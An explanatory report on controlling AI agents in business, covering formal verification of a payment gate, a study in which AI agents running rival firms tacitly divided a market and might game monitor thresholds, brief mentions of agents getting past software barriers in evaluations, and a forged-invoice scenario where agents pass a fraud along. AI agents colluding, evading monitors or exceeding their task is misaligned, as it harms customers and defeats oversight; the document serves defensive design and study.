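The engineers first show that the condition holds before the gate receives any requests, because it has released no payments. They then show that no single request can take the gate from a state where the condition holds to one where it doesn't. It follows that no sequence of requests can do so either. A million successful tests wouldn't prove this, because the next request might still break the condition.

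However, the proof doesn't establish whether an invoice is genuine. The gate can check that a manager approved the payment, but not that the manager had good reason to. The specification may also leave something out. A hundred payments of $900 satisfy the condition above, so a company that wants to limit the daily total has to specify that limit and prove it separately.

Proofs also depend on assumptions about everything around the program. This one is worthless if an agent can approve payments in the manager's name or reach the bank by another route. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents got past software barriers, not just written instructions. Putting limits in software is good advice, but software has flaws that capable agents now find, which is the best argument for verification. If agents can reach a dozen other systems, verifying only the payment gate can leave flaws in those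 systems for them to exploit.

Most companies therefore don't need a proof of this kind. A company whose small team of agents pays invoices would get most of the benefit from an ordinary, well-tested gate, which its bank may already offer. A proof is easier to justify where one wrong action could do great or irreversible damage. No such proof will stop one agent from misleading another, because nobody knows how to write "don't mislead your colleagues" as a condition that software can check.

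### A written ban compared with enforcement

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested how much a written rule achieves without anything to enforce it. Two agents ran rival firms that could each make the same two products. In every round they chose how much of each to make, and the price of a product fell as their combined output *Q* rose:

*P* = α − *Q*/β.

An earlier experiment that this one built on used α = 100 and β = 2. With those values, a combined output of 80 units sells at 60 each, and an output of 60 sells at 70. Both firms can therefore gain if each cuts back on a different product and leaves it to the other. Customers then pay more for both products. Nobody told the agents to divide the market this way. They couldn't message each other and saw only past prices, quantities, profits and market shares.

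The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far the firms had divided the market, compared with what independent competition would produce. They ran the game 90 times under each of three conditions: with no rule, with a written ban on collusion in the agents' prompts, and with a program that monitored the market and penalized signs of division.

| Condition | Severe division | Strong or severe division | Average score |
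|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50.0% | 71.1% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% | 3.02 |
| Outside enforcement | 5.6% | 24.4% | 1.82 |

Under the written ban, the number of severe cases fell from 45 to 40, which could easily be chance. The average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement lowered the score for all six combinations of models.

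The enforcement program issued warnings, fined firms between 35% and 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort suspended a firm for a few rounds, but it didn't block anything. The penalties are meant to make dividing the market unprofitable. If dividing the market earns a firm an extra Δπ per round, the program detects it with probability *p*, and the penalty is *S*, then the program deters the firm only if *pS* ≥ Δπ. With an extra profit of $300 and a one in three chance of detection, the penalty must be at least $900.

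Reading the rules wasn't enough to make the agents comply. The program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. The improvement may also look larger than it was, because the program and the researchers' scores used some of the same measures of market division. An agent that learned to stay just below the program's thresholds would also have scored well. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds and that a market with two firms is very simple.

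The firms never communicated, so their behavior is hardly collusion in the sense of a shared plan. That makes it more troublesome for a company, because there are no incriminating messages to find or block. The company would have to look at results, such as two purchasing agents that always buy from different suppliers.

Fines worked here because the agents' job was to make a profit. An agent that pays invoices has no profit to lose, so a company would have to take away its permissions instead. Pairs of firms that ran on different companies' models divided the market about as much as pairs that shared a model, which suggests that a company shouldn't expect mixing vendors alone to prevent collusion. Anderson still recommends that the model monitoring a group of agents come from a different family, which is sensible because copies of one model may fail in the same way.

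### Three agents and a false invoice

Suppose a company has three agents. The inbox agent reads incoming mail, the records agent keeps the supplier file, and the payment agent pays invoices. A forged message arrives that appears to come from Northfield, a regular paper supplier. It contains a fake invoice for $8,000, a new bank account number that isn't Northfield's, and a false claim that the finance director has approved both.

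The company starts with only written rules. Agents must confirm any change of bank details and ask a manager before paying more than $5,000. The inbox agent tells the records agent that Northfield has changed banks with the director's approval. It leaves out the sender's address, which was slightly wrong. The records agent treats the inbox agent's message as confirmation and updates the file. The payment agent sees that the invoice matches the file, reads that the director has approved it, and pays.

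None of the three agents intended to break a rule, and each could cite a colleague's message as its reason. The file is also still wrong, so the company will pay the thief again next month when Northfield sends a genuine invoice.

This won't necessarily happen, since any of the agents might notice the address or ask the director. But the company is relying on at least one of them to be suspicious, even though a colleague has told each of them that everything is in order.

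Now suppose the company applies least privilege, giving each agent only the access its job requires. The records agent can propose a change of bank details, but only an employee can make it, and the payment agent can pay only accounts in the file. If the employee rejects the change, the worst likely outcome is that the company pays the real Northfield $8,000 it doesn't owe, which it can probably get back. But if the employee approves the change based on the inbox agent's summary, the thief still gets the money.

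Verifying senders would stop the forged message earlier, because the mail system would check that it came from the supplier's registered address before any agent read it. The result of the check should stay attached to the message, so that later agents can tell a verified request from another agent's retelling of one.

If the message gets through anyway, a separate payment check looks for a matching purchase order and delivery record. This check is ordinary software that the agents can't edit or persuade. Northfield delivered nothing for this invoice, so the check blocks the payment. The check must use its own copy of the bank details, which an employee has confirmed by phoning a number from the original contract, because using the agents' supplier file would repeat their mistake.

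Finally, any payment above $5,000 waits until a manager approves it in the payment software. A message that mentions the finance director no longer counts as approval. The manager should see the original message and the order, because a manager who sees only the agents' summary has to rely on their account, as the payment agent did.

| Measure | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Almost nothing | Agents that misapply a rule or believe someone else has met it |
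| Least privilege | Setting up permissions, and staff time for genuine changes | Mistakes within an agent's permissions |
| Verified senders | Enrolling suppliers, and delays to genuine mail that fails the check | Fraud from a supplier's real account, and errors in agents' own messages |
| Separate payment check | Purchase orders for everything, and a second set of bank details to maintain | False orders or delivery records |
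| Human approval above $5,000 | Managers' time | Smaller payments, and approvals given without looking |

Lowering the approval threshold can make the company less safe. Suppose the company gets 50 invoices a month above $5,000 and 400 above $1,000, and a proper review takes ten minutes. Managers would spend a little over eight hours a month on approvals with a $5,000 threshold, but almost 67 hours with a $1,000 threshold. With that many invoices to review, they would probably start clicking "approve" without reading.

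People aren't a reliable final safeguard. In AISI's incident, the maintainer had one piece of code to accept or reject, and caught that it was malicious. OpenAI's staff had to interpret an unfamiliar pattern of activity, and they let the evaluation continue after looking at a real warning. Human approval probably works best when the reviewer has a specific action to judge and the original evidence at hand, as the maintainer did.

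If the company could add only one measure beyond written rules, the payment check would be a good choice. It would have blocked this invoice even if all three agents had believed the message or conspired to pay it.

### Official guidance

Governments have said more about their priorities for agent security than about detailed rules. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Agents of Chaos* reports that the initiative names agent identity, authorization and security as the priority areas for standards. In the invoice example, verifying senders addresses identity, and least privilege addresses authorization.

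Britain's AISI tells businesses that standard cyber hygiene is still the most effective response. It advises them to be careful with outside code, make the board responsible for cyber security, sign up to the National Cyber Security Centre's free Early Warning service, and require suppliers to have Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic security. Most of this advice is about defending against other people's agents. AISI's lessons for its own tests are more useful to a company that runs its own agents. AISI staff will now have to justify internet access each time, watch agents while they run, and assume when designing a test that an agent may go beyond its task.

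Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sets out priorities for AI safety research and covers monitoring, incident response and the infrastructure that agents need. A companion report covers managing the risks of agents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has collected emerging practices for each layer of an agent, including the model, its guardrails, its tools and its harness (the program that runs the model in a loop). The Forum describes these practices as preliminary and lists unsolved technical problems.

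Martin is wary of rushing to pass a new law after every incident, but sees no alternative to a system of accountability for what agents do, because people create them and give them their tasks. In the invoice example, the company can't hold the records agent responsible for the $8,000. Before it switches the agents on, it should decide which employee is accountable for the supplier file and who has the authority to stop all three agents.
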